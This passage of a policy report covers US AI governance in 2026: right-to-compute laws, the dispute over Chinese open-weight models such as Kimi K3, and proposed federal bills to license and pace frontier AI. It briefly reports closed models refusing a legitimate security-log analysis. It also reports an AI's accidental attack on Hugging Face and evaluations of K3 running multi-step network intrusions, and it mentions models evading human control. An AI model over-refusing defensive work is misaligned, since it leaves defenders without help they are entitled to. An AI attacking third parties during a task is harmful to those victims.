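The first two changes gave governments somewhat more room to regulate, while the others removed most of the protection for infrastructure. An operator must now write a "reasonable" policy that considers a recognized standard, but the act sets no deadline or penalty. The requirement covers only systems that make or strongly influence a "consequential decision", which the act doesn't define. Public summaries are out of date. LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025), for example, still describes the law as "requiring shutdowns". Barkley and Chinault, in *Right to Compute Explained*, praise the law for pairing liberty with "targeted safeguards". This is generous, because an operator can write the policy after the AI is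 already running the equipment.

### Backers and spread

Barkley and Chinault, who work for the pro-technology Abundance Institute, credit the Frontier Institute, a Montana think tank, with getting the law passed. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for state legislators, now promotes the idea nationally. It featured its own model Right to Compute Act in an AI policy toolkit in March 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026). According to ALEC's *Communications and Technology*, the idea is attractive because it moves the burden of proof from the citizen to the government.

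After Montana passed its right-to-compute law, supporters came closest to a second in New Hampshire. A House committee approved a bill 15 to 0, and the full House passed it by voice vote in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *relative to the right to compute*. The bill mirrored ALEC's model, and the House rejected proposed safeguards for data centers and AI the same week, according to Business NH Magazine's *'Right to compute' bill passes House while proposed data center precautions flop*. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, told legislators that the bill was "not a shield for bad actors". The bill went to interim study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*. The New Hampshire House had earlier killed a constitutional amendment that, unlike Montana's statute, would have bound future legislatures.

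Legislators introduced similar bills in Ohio and South Carolina. Gizmodo's *Right to Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US* also lists South Dakota and reports that an Idaho bill failed in committee. It notes that the laws suit companies rushing to build data centers. Montana's act lets governments deal with nuisances such as noise, but a town's outright ban on data centers might have to pass the act's full test.

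Most legislators interested in data centers are moving in the opposite direction from right-to-compute laws. Bernard (2026) found in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* that only 11 percent of 473 recent data center bills offered new or larger incentives for construction, down from 32 percent in his previous count.

Right-to-compute advocates also disagree with Buterin about what counts as a threat. Barkley and Chinault list SB 1047 as an infringement they want to prevent. They admit that its thresholds targeted only the largest developers, but fear it would have set a precedent for regulating smaller ones. Buterin did not think the bill threatened open source. The weekly signatures he suggested would restrict industrial computing far more than SB 1047 would have.

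### Who controls decentralized projects

Decentralized projects claim that many people control them, but this is often true of only some parts. Thousands of people may own the computers, but very few companies design the chips in them. Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI computing power counts only chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. A network that runs on these chips depends on those companies and on the governments that regulate their exports.

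Decentralized AI models are not always independent of large companies. More than 800 computers contributed to Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, but the project further trained QwQ-32B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba had built. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting. Contributing a computer also doesn't give its owner a say over the model's data or design.

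Tokens can give contributors a vote, but usually in proportion to their wealth. Buterin describes an Ethereum poll called Carbonvote that counted coins, so a few rich holders dominated the result. A fairly small group of developers makes most technical decisions about Ethereum on regular calls. Bittensor carries a similar risk, because the participants who score contributors' work, and so affect their pay, have more influence when more tokens back them.

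Funding can be just as concentrated. Balvi and CryptoRelief, two organizations that paid for much of the pandemic work Buterin praises, got their money from a single windfall of Shiba Inu coins in 2021. Buterin has promoted ways for communities to decide which public projects to fund, but he admits that open votes tend to become popularity contests and that expert panels favor people with personal connections.

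Buterin also has some evidence that a community can reduce concentration. More than 70 percent of the computers that secure Ethereum once ran the same program, Prysm, so a single bug could have disrupted most of the network. Prysm's share fell below 45 percent after people made a deliberate effort to switch, and Buterin stresses that the market did not do this by itself. He doubts that similar efforts could keep a balance among superintelligent AIs, because the strongest one might improve itself too quickly for the others to catch up.

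## The fight over open-weight models in summer 2026

Many decentralized projects build on models released by large companies, and by mid-2026 the strongest of those models were Chinese. In July a new one, Kimi K3, led Trump administration officials to consider restricting Chinese open-weight models. More than 250 companies and other organizations, but not Anthropic, signed a letter defending open weights, and the administration soon backed down. The main participants argued about limited measures and whether these would amount to a ban. None of them publicly asked for a ban on all open models.

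### Kimi K3

The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. At first, customers could use it only through Moonshot's own service, but the company published the weights on 27 July, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that the model ranked third on one index of AI ability and first on a test of web programming. Moonshot said that K3 trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that it was about six months behind. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open models, estimated the gap at three to five months in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*.

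Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported in June that American companies were already turning to Chinese models to save money. David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on AI, cited K3 to argue against federal approval of new models. He wrote that the United States was "tying itself in knots" with rules that other countries would ignore, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. National security officials wanted to act against the Chinese companies instead. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale and of using restricted Nvidia chips through Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions within hours, according to Stout's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026).

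Moonshot denied the distillation. Anthropic had earlier reported that three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That history makes the charge plausible but does not show how much Fable contributed to K3. Lambert thought Fable had appeared too late to have much effect. Mowshowitz thought Moonshot had clearly learned from Claude, probably mostly from Fable, but that this was far from the whole explanation. If either is right, stopping distillation would slow Chinese developers, but they could still compete.

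### The restrictions officials considered

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes four 2025 plans to restrict Chinese models. Officials who wanted lighter regulation blocked all four. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and Chinese models had become much stronger. Officials then revived some of the old ideas and added new ones, according to Just Security and The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation.

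| Measure | Discussed in | Intended effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding Chinese developers to the Entity List | 2025 and 2026 | US companies need a license to supply them | Does not stop Americans from downloading a public file |
| Official security warnings | 2025 and 2026 | Companies avoid Chinese models by choice | Hard to challenge, even if the evidence is poor |
| Executive order on hosting | 2025 | Hosts must guarantee security and pay for breaches | No host can guarantee security, so this is close to a ban |
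| Supply-chain rules | 2025 | The Commerce Department restricts the models as risky foreign technology | Cannot recall existing copies |
| Sanctions under emergency powers | 2026 | Americans may not do business with the developers | The law exempts informational materials |
| Ban on cloud companies dealing with the developers | 2026 | Large hosts drop the models | Other companies can still run the files themselves |
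| Ban on government use | 2026 | Federal agencies stop using the models | Leaves private use alone |

The Entity List names foreign organizations that US companies may not supply with certain goods, software or technology without a license. A listing limits what Americans send to a developer, and freely published software generally falls outside the export rules anyway. Stout's reading of the law is therefore more convincing than Axios's report that a listing would effectively cut off American access to a developer's models. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, was already on the list, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, yet two major American coding platforms had built its models into their products.

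Sanctions would probably have been challenged in court. When the government tried to restrict TikTok in 2020, judges relied on the exemption for informational materials to block parts of the plan. Supply-chain rules have better precedents. The Commerce Department used them in 2024 to ban products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, and in January 2025 to keep Chinese technology out of internet-connected cars. A similar rule could stop American companies from hosting Chinese models, though it could do little about copies that people run on their own servers.

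### Sacks, Ball and official warnings

The mildest measure on the list caused the most argument. On 17 July, Dean Ball, who had helped write the administration's AI Action Plan before becoming OpenAI's head of strategic futures, posted about K3 (reposted in full by onusoz, 2026). He guessed that the administration would eventually see that its "best strategy" was to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open models. Agencies could do this through informal guidance, such as a Federal Reserve bulletin about possible backdoors. The guidance "needn't be that well justified", he wrote, because regulated companies would back away from the models anyway.

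Sacks asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture that would benefit his new employer, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). The AI Daily Brief's *The Fight Over Which AI Models You Can Use* (2026) reports that Sacks also condemned the "weaponization of regulatory uncertainty". Ball answered that he had not endorsed poorly justified warnings. His original post only partly supports him. Although he presented the plan as a prediction, he also described a "happy middle ground" in which the warnings would scare off banks but not the large cloud companies.

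Ball pointed out that several agencies, including the Pentagon, had already blocked their employees from using Chinese AI, and that regulated companies had noticed. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called Ball the AI industry's "supreme village idiot" and said the restrictions had gone through a "democratic process". Congress had in fact passed a law in 2026 that limited some uses of models from DeepSeek and its parent company, High Flyer, according to Webull. But Ball's prediction was plausible, since the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office had considered such an advisory the year before.

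Sacks had the better argument about the method. Daniel Bernstein could sue in the 1990s because officials told him he needed a license. A bank that drops a model after reading a vague bulletin has no decision to appeal, and nobody has to prove that the model has a backdoor. That is a reason to require evidence for warnings rather than to stop issuing them. For example, CAISI, the federal office that tests AI models, found that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Customers can check a warning based on published tests like these.

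### The letter

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July. OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, and the list eventually reached about 270 names. The signatories include much of the older anti-gatekeeping coalition: Mozilla, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Andreessen Horowitz and two builders of decentralized training, Prime Intellect and Nous Research. Lambert's publication also signed, but no labor union or anti-monopoly group did. The letter, which does not mention China, asks the government to expand access to computing power, invest in shared training data and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

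It argues that open weights increase competition by letting many organizations build on advanced models, which lowers prices. There is good evidence for the lower prices. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on hacking tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, the open GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and a comparable closed model from Anthropic cost $15.17. But running a free model still requires hardware. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, far too many for an ordinary computer, and Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it was running short of chips. K3's license also requires any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. Much of the new competition is therefore among companies that already own data centers.

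Ball objected that open models discourage investment in better ones. He thought that if open models won, the state would end up providing AI as a public service, which he called "full AI communism". Lambert agrees that lower profits would slow the leading companies, but he welcomes this because it would spread power and give society more time. Stout replies that companies have built huge businesses on Linux, a free operating system. The comparison works well for companies that use models but is weaker for those that train them, because volunteers can write an operating system in their spare time but cannot train a frontier model that way.

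The letter is most persuasive on customer control. A company that runs its own copy of a model can keep its data private, and AISI adds that no provider can change or withdraw the copy. Anthropic's customers had just lost access to its two best models for nearly three weeks in June, when federal export controls took them offline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. But owning a copy does not give a customer control over how the developer trained it, and running the model on an American server would not fix flaws from that training. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt touched on subjects that China's Communist Party considers sensitive.

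There was less disagreement about distillation than the threats of sanctions suggested. The letter defends it as a common technique but accepts that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern. Kratsios made almost the same distinction, as Axios explains in *White House draws new AI line on China*. The remaining disagreement was over who should enforce it. Stout would leave most of the work to the companies whose models are being copied, because they can see the suspicious accounts and payments. Just Security proposes sending complaints to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe intellectual property. Either approach would be slower than sanctions, but under the second, a company would have to prove its case to the commission before the government punished anyone.

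### Anthropic's reply

Dario Amodei answered in a post that Anthropic published on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He worries most that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. He argued that such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret, so whether American businesses use its public models doesn't affect that risk. He also worries about cyberattacks and biological attacks, but thinks "legitimate US businesses" are unlikely to commit them.

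Amodei wanted the United States to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and to act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. He also wanted mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

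The testing rule would set the same requirements for open and closed models, but open models would probably fail more often because users can remove their safeguards, which was also the problem under SB 1047's release rule. If a model was safe only behind a company's controls, mandatory testing would in effect ban the release of its weights. Amodei answered that tests should decide which models these are, and he hoped new training methods would make open models safer.

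He also conceded that testing would have to be global to be effective. Without China's agreement, an American rule could keep a Chinese model that failed testing off American cloud services but not off the internet, so it would do more to protect ordinary customers than to stop a terrorist. Just Security supports that kind of market rule and points out that China already requires foreign models to pass its review before companies offer them to the public there.

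### Attack and defense in cybersecurity

Amodei agreed with much of the letter but rejected its claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The best evidence for that claim came from OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face that month. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, which meant submitting real attack commands. Closed models refused because they could not distinguish a victim from a hacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

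Closed companies could fix this by loosening restrictions for approved defenders, and Uren reports that Anthropic and OpenAI already do so for some security firms and researchers. The companies would then be deciding who counts as a defender, which is a fairly ordinary form of gatekeeping. A small company might not have applied for approval before it was attacked.

Attackers gain from open models too. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on K3. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American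 models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 browser flaws, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so about 20 times.

The simulated network had no active defenders, so K3 would do worse against a well-protected company. But K3's safeguards did not stop it from attacking, and many real networks are poorly defended. Failed attempts are also cheap. AISI estimated that one full attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

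In computer security, timing seems to matter more than whether a model is open. Once defenders find a flaw, they can send everyone a fix, so they benefit from strong models if they get them before attackers do. The Linux kernel project disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days that July, and Uren thinks AI tools probably found them. Lambert, who supports open models, calls their lag behind the best closed models a "natural buffer". Delaying open release by some months therefore looks better than releasing models immediately or never, as long as people install the fixes.

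### Attack and defense in biology

The letter does not mention biology, where Amodei's objection is much stronger. He fears that a capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the US COVID-19 vaccine program. Wide access to models would help vaccine researchers, but much of the time goes to trials, manufacturing and distribution, which a downloaded model does little to shorten.

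Attackers also need manual skill and a working laboratory, which a model's instructions cannot supply, though experts disagree about how much protection this offers. There is little evidence on K3's biological risk. The British and American institutes tested only its cyber abilities, and Mowshowitz complains that nobody routinely tests open models for biological risk. He passes on reports that K3 had no safeguards on virology. K3 also beat several leading closed models on a computational biology benchmark, but the benchmark measures research judgment, not the ability to make weapons.

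Ball thought that open models as capable as K3 made the world slightly more dangerous, though not noticeably, and that later ones would do so noticeably. The case for testing before release is stronger in biology than in computer security, because defenders against biological threats would need years to catch up. In 2024 NTIA advised the government to gather evidence before restricting open weights, which is hard to do if nobody runs the tests.

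### Who stood to gain

Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, so it gains when more companies use them. Forlini (2026) explains in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Nvidia also has reason to want new customers because OpenAI and Anthropic are developing their own chips. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, which becomes more attractive when the models that run on it are free. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz accuses such companies of wanting to make everyone's products cheap except their own. Microsoft, for example, has not published Windows' source code. Start-ups like Replit, which builds on other companies' models, openly welcomed the pressure on prices.

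OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell access to closed models, and both were preparing to go public. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the two companies had cited national security to push for restrictions on Chinese rivals. One anonymous source told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies proposed a ban on open models every three to five months. Amodei has denied ever seeking a ban, which conflicts with that account if Anthropic was among those proposing one. His denial is consistent with the Times report, because "restrictions" could have meant limits on chips and distillation.

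OpenAI signed the letter even though cheap open models threaten its profits. Forlini suggests that OpenAI disliked the government deciding which models companies could offer, having had to work closely with officials before its own June release. Signing also didn't commit it to anything. Anthropic lost goodwill by refusing to sign, and Amodei had set out similar views six months earlier, which is some evidence that he meant them. But the measures he wanted would also hurt his company's cheapest competitors.

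### The retreat and the August framework

After the outcry, the administration turned to making American open models more competitive. The companies' lobbying, through the letter and private messages and calls, probably helped. But President Xi Jinping was due to visit in September, and industry officials did not expect harsh measures before then. The administration had also hesitated before the letter. An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List in 2025, but the White House held back to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

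On 4 August officials showed a few companies a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models before release. It covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The government gets 30 days to examine a model, during which the developer must limit its own employees' access. The framework states that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them.

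This was a clear win for the defenders of open weights, but the White House refused to publish the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that the framework was a "de facto licensing regime". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that the government might need to classify its tests but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works" (Mitchell 2026, in *SCOOP*). Officials also told companies that the government might later extend the framework to open models.

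Under the exemption, a developer can keep a dangerous model outside the framework by publishing its weights, which no one can then withdraw. In Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation. Anthropic had meanwhile made its models harder to copy, partly by stopping customers from editing the record of a conversation. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to block Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. The Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

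These steps are close to what Amodei had requested on chips and distillation, and neither stops Americans from downloading K3. They may still reduce the supply of open models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes developers losing methods they had long relied on. If those developers fall behind, American start-ups could lose their best free models even without a government ban.

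## Proposals to license and slow frontier AI in autumn 2026

On 28 July 2026, days after most of the large AI companies had defended open weights, employees of the same companies asked the US government to help find a way to slow AI down. By early December the heads of the leading laboratories wanted binding rules, and members of Congress had published three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. One would create the kind of licensing system that Sam Altman had requested in 2023. Congress had passed none of the bills by 4 December. David Sacks accused the laboratories of seeking protection from competitors, while consumer and safety groups feared that the laboratories would write weak rules for themselves.

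### The laboratories' requests

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, began with 1,134 signatures from people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, endorsed the request but pointed out that they wanted to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. The vagueness probably attracted signatures, since a researcher who wanted a treaty and one who only wanted better measurements could both sign.

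Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained that the employees turned to the government because no laboratory could slow down alone without losing ground to its rivals. In a simple version of the dilemma, two laboratories each value a joint slowdown at 3 and a race at 1. A laboratory that races while the other waits gets 4, and the one that waits gets 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1 when they could have had 3. With a penalty of 2 for racing, each does better by waiting, because racing is then worth 2 if the other waits and −1 if it races, compared with 3 and 0 for waiting.

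Congress can penalize American laboratories but not Chinese ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised this objection in September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted him as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The employees had asked for an international effort, which would meet the objection if it succeeded, but rival governments usually take much longer to reach an agreement than laboratories take to develop a new generation of models.

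In June, Dario Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were far too slow for AI. On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside oversight. Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction, according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei suggested what Congress might require: risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators working inside the laboratories. The government could also block training runs or releases. A laboratory would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, presumably to give evaluators time to find the model's flaws before they carried over to its successor.

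Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published a different plan the same day. They proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and wanted each laboratory to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. They warned that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if people could no longer understand it. Their limit addresses the danger more directly than Amodei's 90-day wait, but it would be much harder to enforce, because regulators can verify a waiting period more easily than they can measure superhuman intelligence.

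Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation". VandeHei and Allen also report that the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, promising to police themselves. Such an accord does little to solve the prisoner's dilemma, since any company can break its promise if it would gain more by racing. Amodei seems to have agreed, writing two months later that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

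### What officials already control

The government could already hold back a model without a licensing law. Its export order in June had taken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone. Fortune reports that officials then found similar capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had to delay the full release and split it into restricted tiers. After that, companies had a strong reason to cooperate with officially voluntary federal reviews, such as the White House's 30-day examination of closed models, introduced in August.

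In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). At its first meeting the Force commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It also asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, to set up a way to report incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). In early December it gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

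Hashim and colleagues think that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. Such a law could also restrain officials if it included clear criteria, a firm deadline and prompt court review, all of which were missing in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case. The August framework has a deadline, but the White House has not published the criteria, and a company that depends on officials' goodwill is unlikely to sue them. Opponents of gatekeeping therefore have some reason to prefer a licensing statute to the current arrangement, even if they would rather have neither.

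### The three bills

The oldest of the bills, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a draft called the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties, seven weeks after publishing that draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The July version would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. It would also override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning technology think tank that considered the bill unusually promising.

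Preemption was still common in September. Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By 20 November Trahan had rewritten FRONTIER to let states exceed its rules. She also added a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI trains its own more powerful successor (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

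Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act a day later. All three bills would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a position that Hashim and colleagues call a "remarkable shift". The table is based on their comparison.

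| | FRONTIER, as revised | MONITOR | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors' parties | Democratic | Democratic | Two Democrats and a Republican |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Compliance with government safety standards |
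| Limits on the speed of development | No | No | Yes, if the regulator requires them |

MONITOR is the only proposal that amounts to a full licensing system, but in practice it may differ little from SAFE. Under SAFE, officials would test a model before the company used it internally or released it, and the commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A developer would not have to wait for a license, but could proceed only if officials did not object. FRONTIER would leave developers the most freedom to decide what counts as safe.

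### Who should do the testing

Supporters of private evaluators think these evaluators can keep up with the technology better than officials can. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, said that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place" would not work, according to Capitol Releases. He wanted a competitive market of verifiers who would be accountable for real-world outcomes. But like the auditors that developers choose under the Illinois law, these verifiers would need an agency that could set standards and remove the lax ones.

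Evaluators may also have too few customers for a healthy market. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which commented on one proposed framework in June, counted roughly five frontier laboratories. An evaluator that lost one of five customers might lose a fifth of its income. The institute suggested that government testing could be faster and more independent, but warned that a requirement to assess every frontier release would be limited by the capacity of CAISI, the federal testing office. If CAISI had too few staff, releases would either wait in a queue or go ahead with little scrutiny.

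Government evaluators would check the power of a few companies by giving the public's representatives direct knowledge of what those companies were building, but they would also concentrate power in the administration of the day by giving it access to the most capable systems in the world before anyone else had them. An agency that also answers to Congress and the courts would be a better choice for this job than one that reports only to the White House. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "strong government oversight and due process", along with civil penalties and a "targeted" emergency power for serious and immediate dangers.

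Schiff's own bill, MONITOR, is a little surprising because it uses outside organizations. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and wanted a law to require them at every company. SAFE, which places government evaluators inside the laboratories, comes closer to that idea, although Schiff might reply that government employees are not independent of the government.

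### Liability, coverage and pacing

SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. After an accident like OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July, the victim could probably seek compensation without showing that anyone at OpenAI meant to cause harm. Companies that had to pay for such accidents would have a reason to prevent them even when inspectors noticed nothing. The Institute for Security and Technology thought liability would give a framework's other duties consequences, but that it was also the hardest part to turn into a workable standard.

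According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June draft behind FRONTIER defined a frontier developer as one with revenue above $50 million and kept the heaviest duties for those above $500 million. State laws impose their lighter duties regardless of revenue, so the federal draft was more lenient toward small companies. A revenue test would also miss well-funded laboratories with nothing to sell, as California's does. The office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes SAFE as a bill for "frontier labs" but gives no figure.

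The most original part of SAFE would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or limit the inputs to their development. CAISI could also require the company to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be the easiest to check, but better algorithms let a company make more progress with the same hardware, as DeepSeek showed. Limits on capabilities would cover those gains, but only if regulators could agree on how to measure capabilities.

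Most of SAFE's duties would take effect 18 months after it became law, so if the president signed it on 1 January 2027, they would start in July 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027. The commerce secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would begin almost immediately. For about a year and a half, the government would therefore have its strongest power without the standards and routine testing meant to inform its use. Critics who worry about arbitrary officials and those who worry about dangerous models both have reason to want a shorter delay.

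### What would happen to open weights

Hashim and colleagues mention no ban on open weights in any of the three bills. But SAFE could stop American companies from publishing the weights of their strongest models, depending on how officials wrote the safety standards. If a model had to remain safe after users removed its safeguards, open models would face the same difficulty as under SB 1047. If the standards covered only the model as released, they would barely restrict open weights, but they would not address the most obvious way to misuse them, which is to remove the safeguards.

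Officials would probably be stricter with open models even under identical standards, because they could not undo a mistaken approval. Fear of liability could also keep a company from publishing weights that the regulator had approved. If thousands of people run modified copies and one copy attacks a hospital's network, a court would have to decide whether that copy was still the original developer's model and whether the action was unintended.

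Under the July text of FRONTIER, a catastrophic risk did not include information that people could find in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model" (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A developer could cite a university textbook, but not a rival's open model, to show that its model added little risk. Like a similar clause in SB 1047, this closed the loophole in NTIA's approach to marginal risk. But an American company might have to withhold a model even though a Chinese model with the same abilities was free online.

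None of the bills could place an evaluator in Moonshot's offices in Beijing or stop people from downloading its models. The bills would probably change nothing directly for models below the frontier, which include most of those that researchers and start-ups use. SAFE would therefore let officials end open-weight release only for the best American models, but defenders of open weights dislike even that. When Anthropic proposed mandatory testing in July, Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt, wrote that the company merely wanted to ban everything that makes open models good.

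### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially a lab that sells a single family of models. According to VandeHei and Allen, he wrote that such checks would not work for the "long tail of small custom models" that other businesses are building.

The usual reply is that high thresholds would limit the rules to frontier developers. VandeHei and Allen also mention the reply that small models can be dangerous, especially when people can download them and remove their safeguards. These replies conflict, because if safety advocates persuade Congress that small models are dangerous, the thresholds will come down and Sacks's objection will be a good one. His prediction doesn't describe the present bills well, but it is a reasonable warning about how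 they might change.

The waiting period Amodei proposed is also an odd request for a monopolist. If Chinese developers did not wait, a pause of up to three months between model generations could erase most of the three-to-five-month lead that Nathan Lambert thought the American leaders had. Established companies would gain more from a rule that delayed newcomers, such as a license that took years to obtain.

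The suspicion of a cartel is harder to dismiss. Marc Andreessen warned in 2023 that large AI companies wanted a cartel under government protection, and a joint slowdown resembles one more closely than the licenses he was writing about. Members of an ordinary cartel face the same prisoner's dilemma described above: they agree to produce less, each is tempted to cheat, and all would benefit if the law punished cheating. Unlike an ordinary cartel's restraint, slower AI development benefits the public if it prevents a disaster, but it may also let companies earn more from each model before they have to replace it. Having officials set the pace instead of the companies would help, as would letting other developers catch up while the leaders wait.

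Licensing could also lead to censorship, since an office that approves models before release might refuse one because of the political views in its output. FRONTIER's July definition of catastrophic risk gives officials little room to do this, because it covers such things as cyberattacks, murder, theft and models that evade human control. SAFE leaves the safety standards to the government, so its text would need similar limits to give the same protection.

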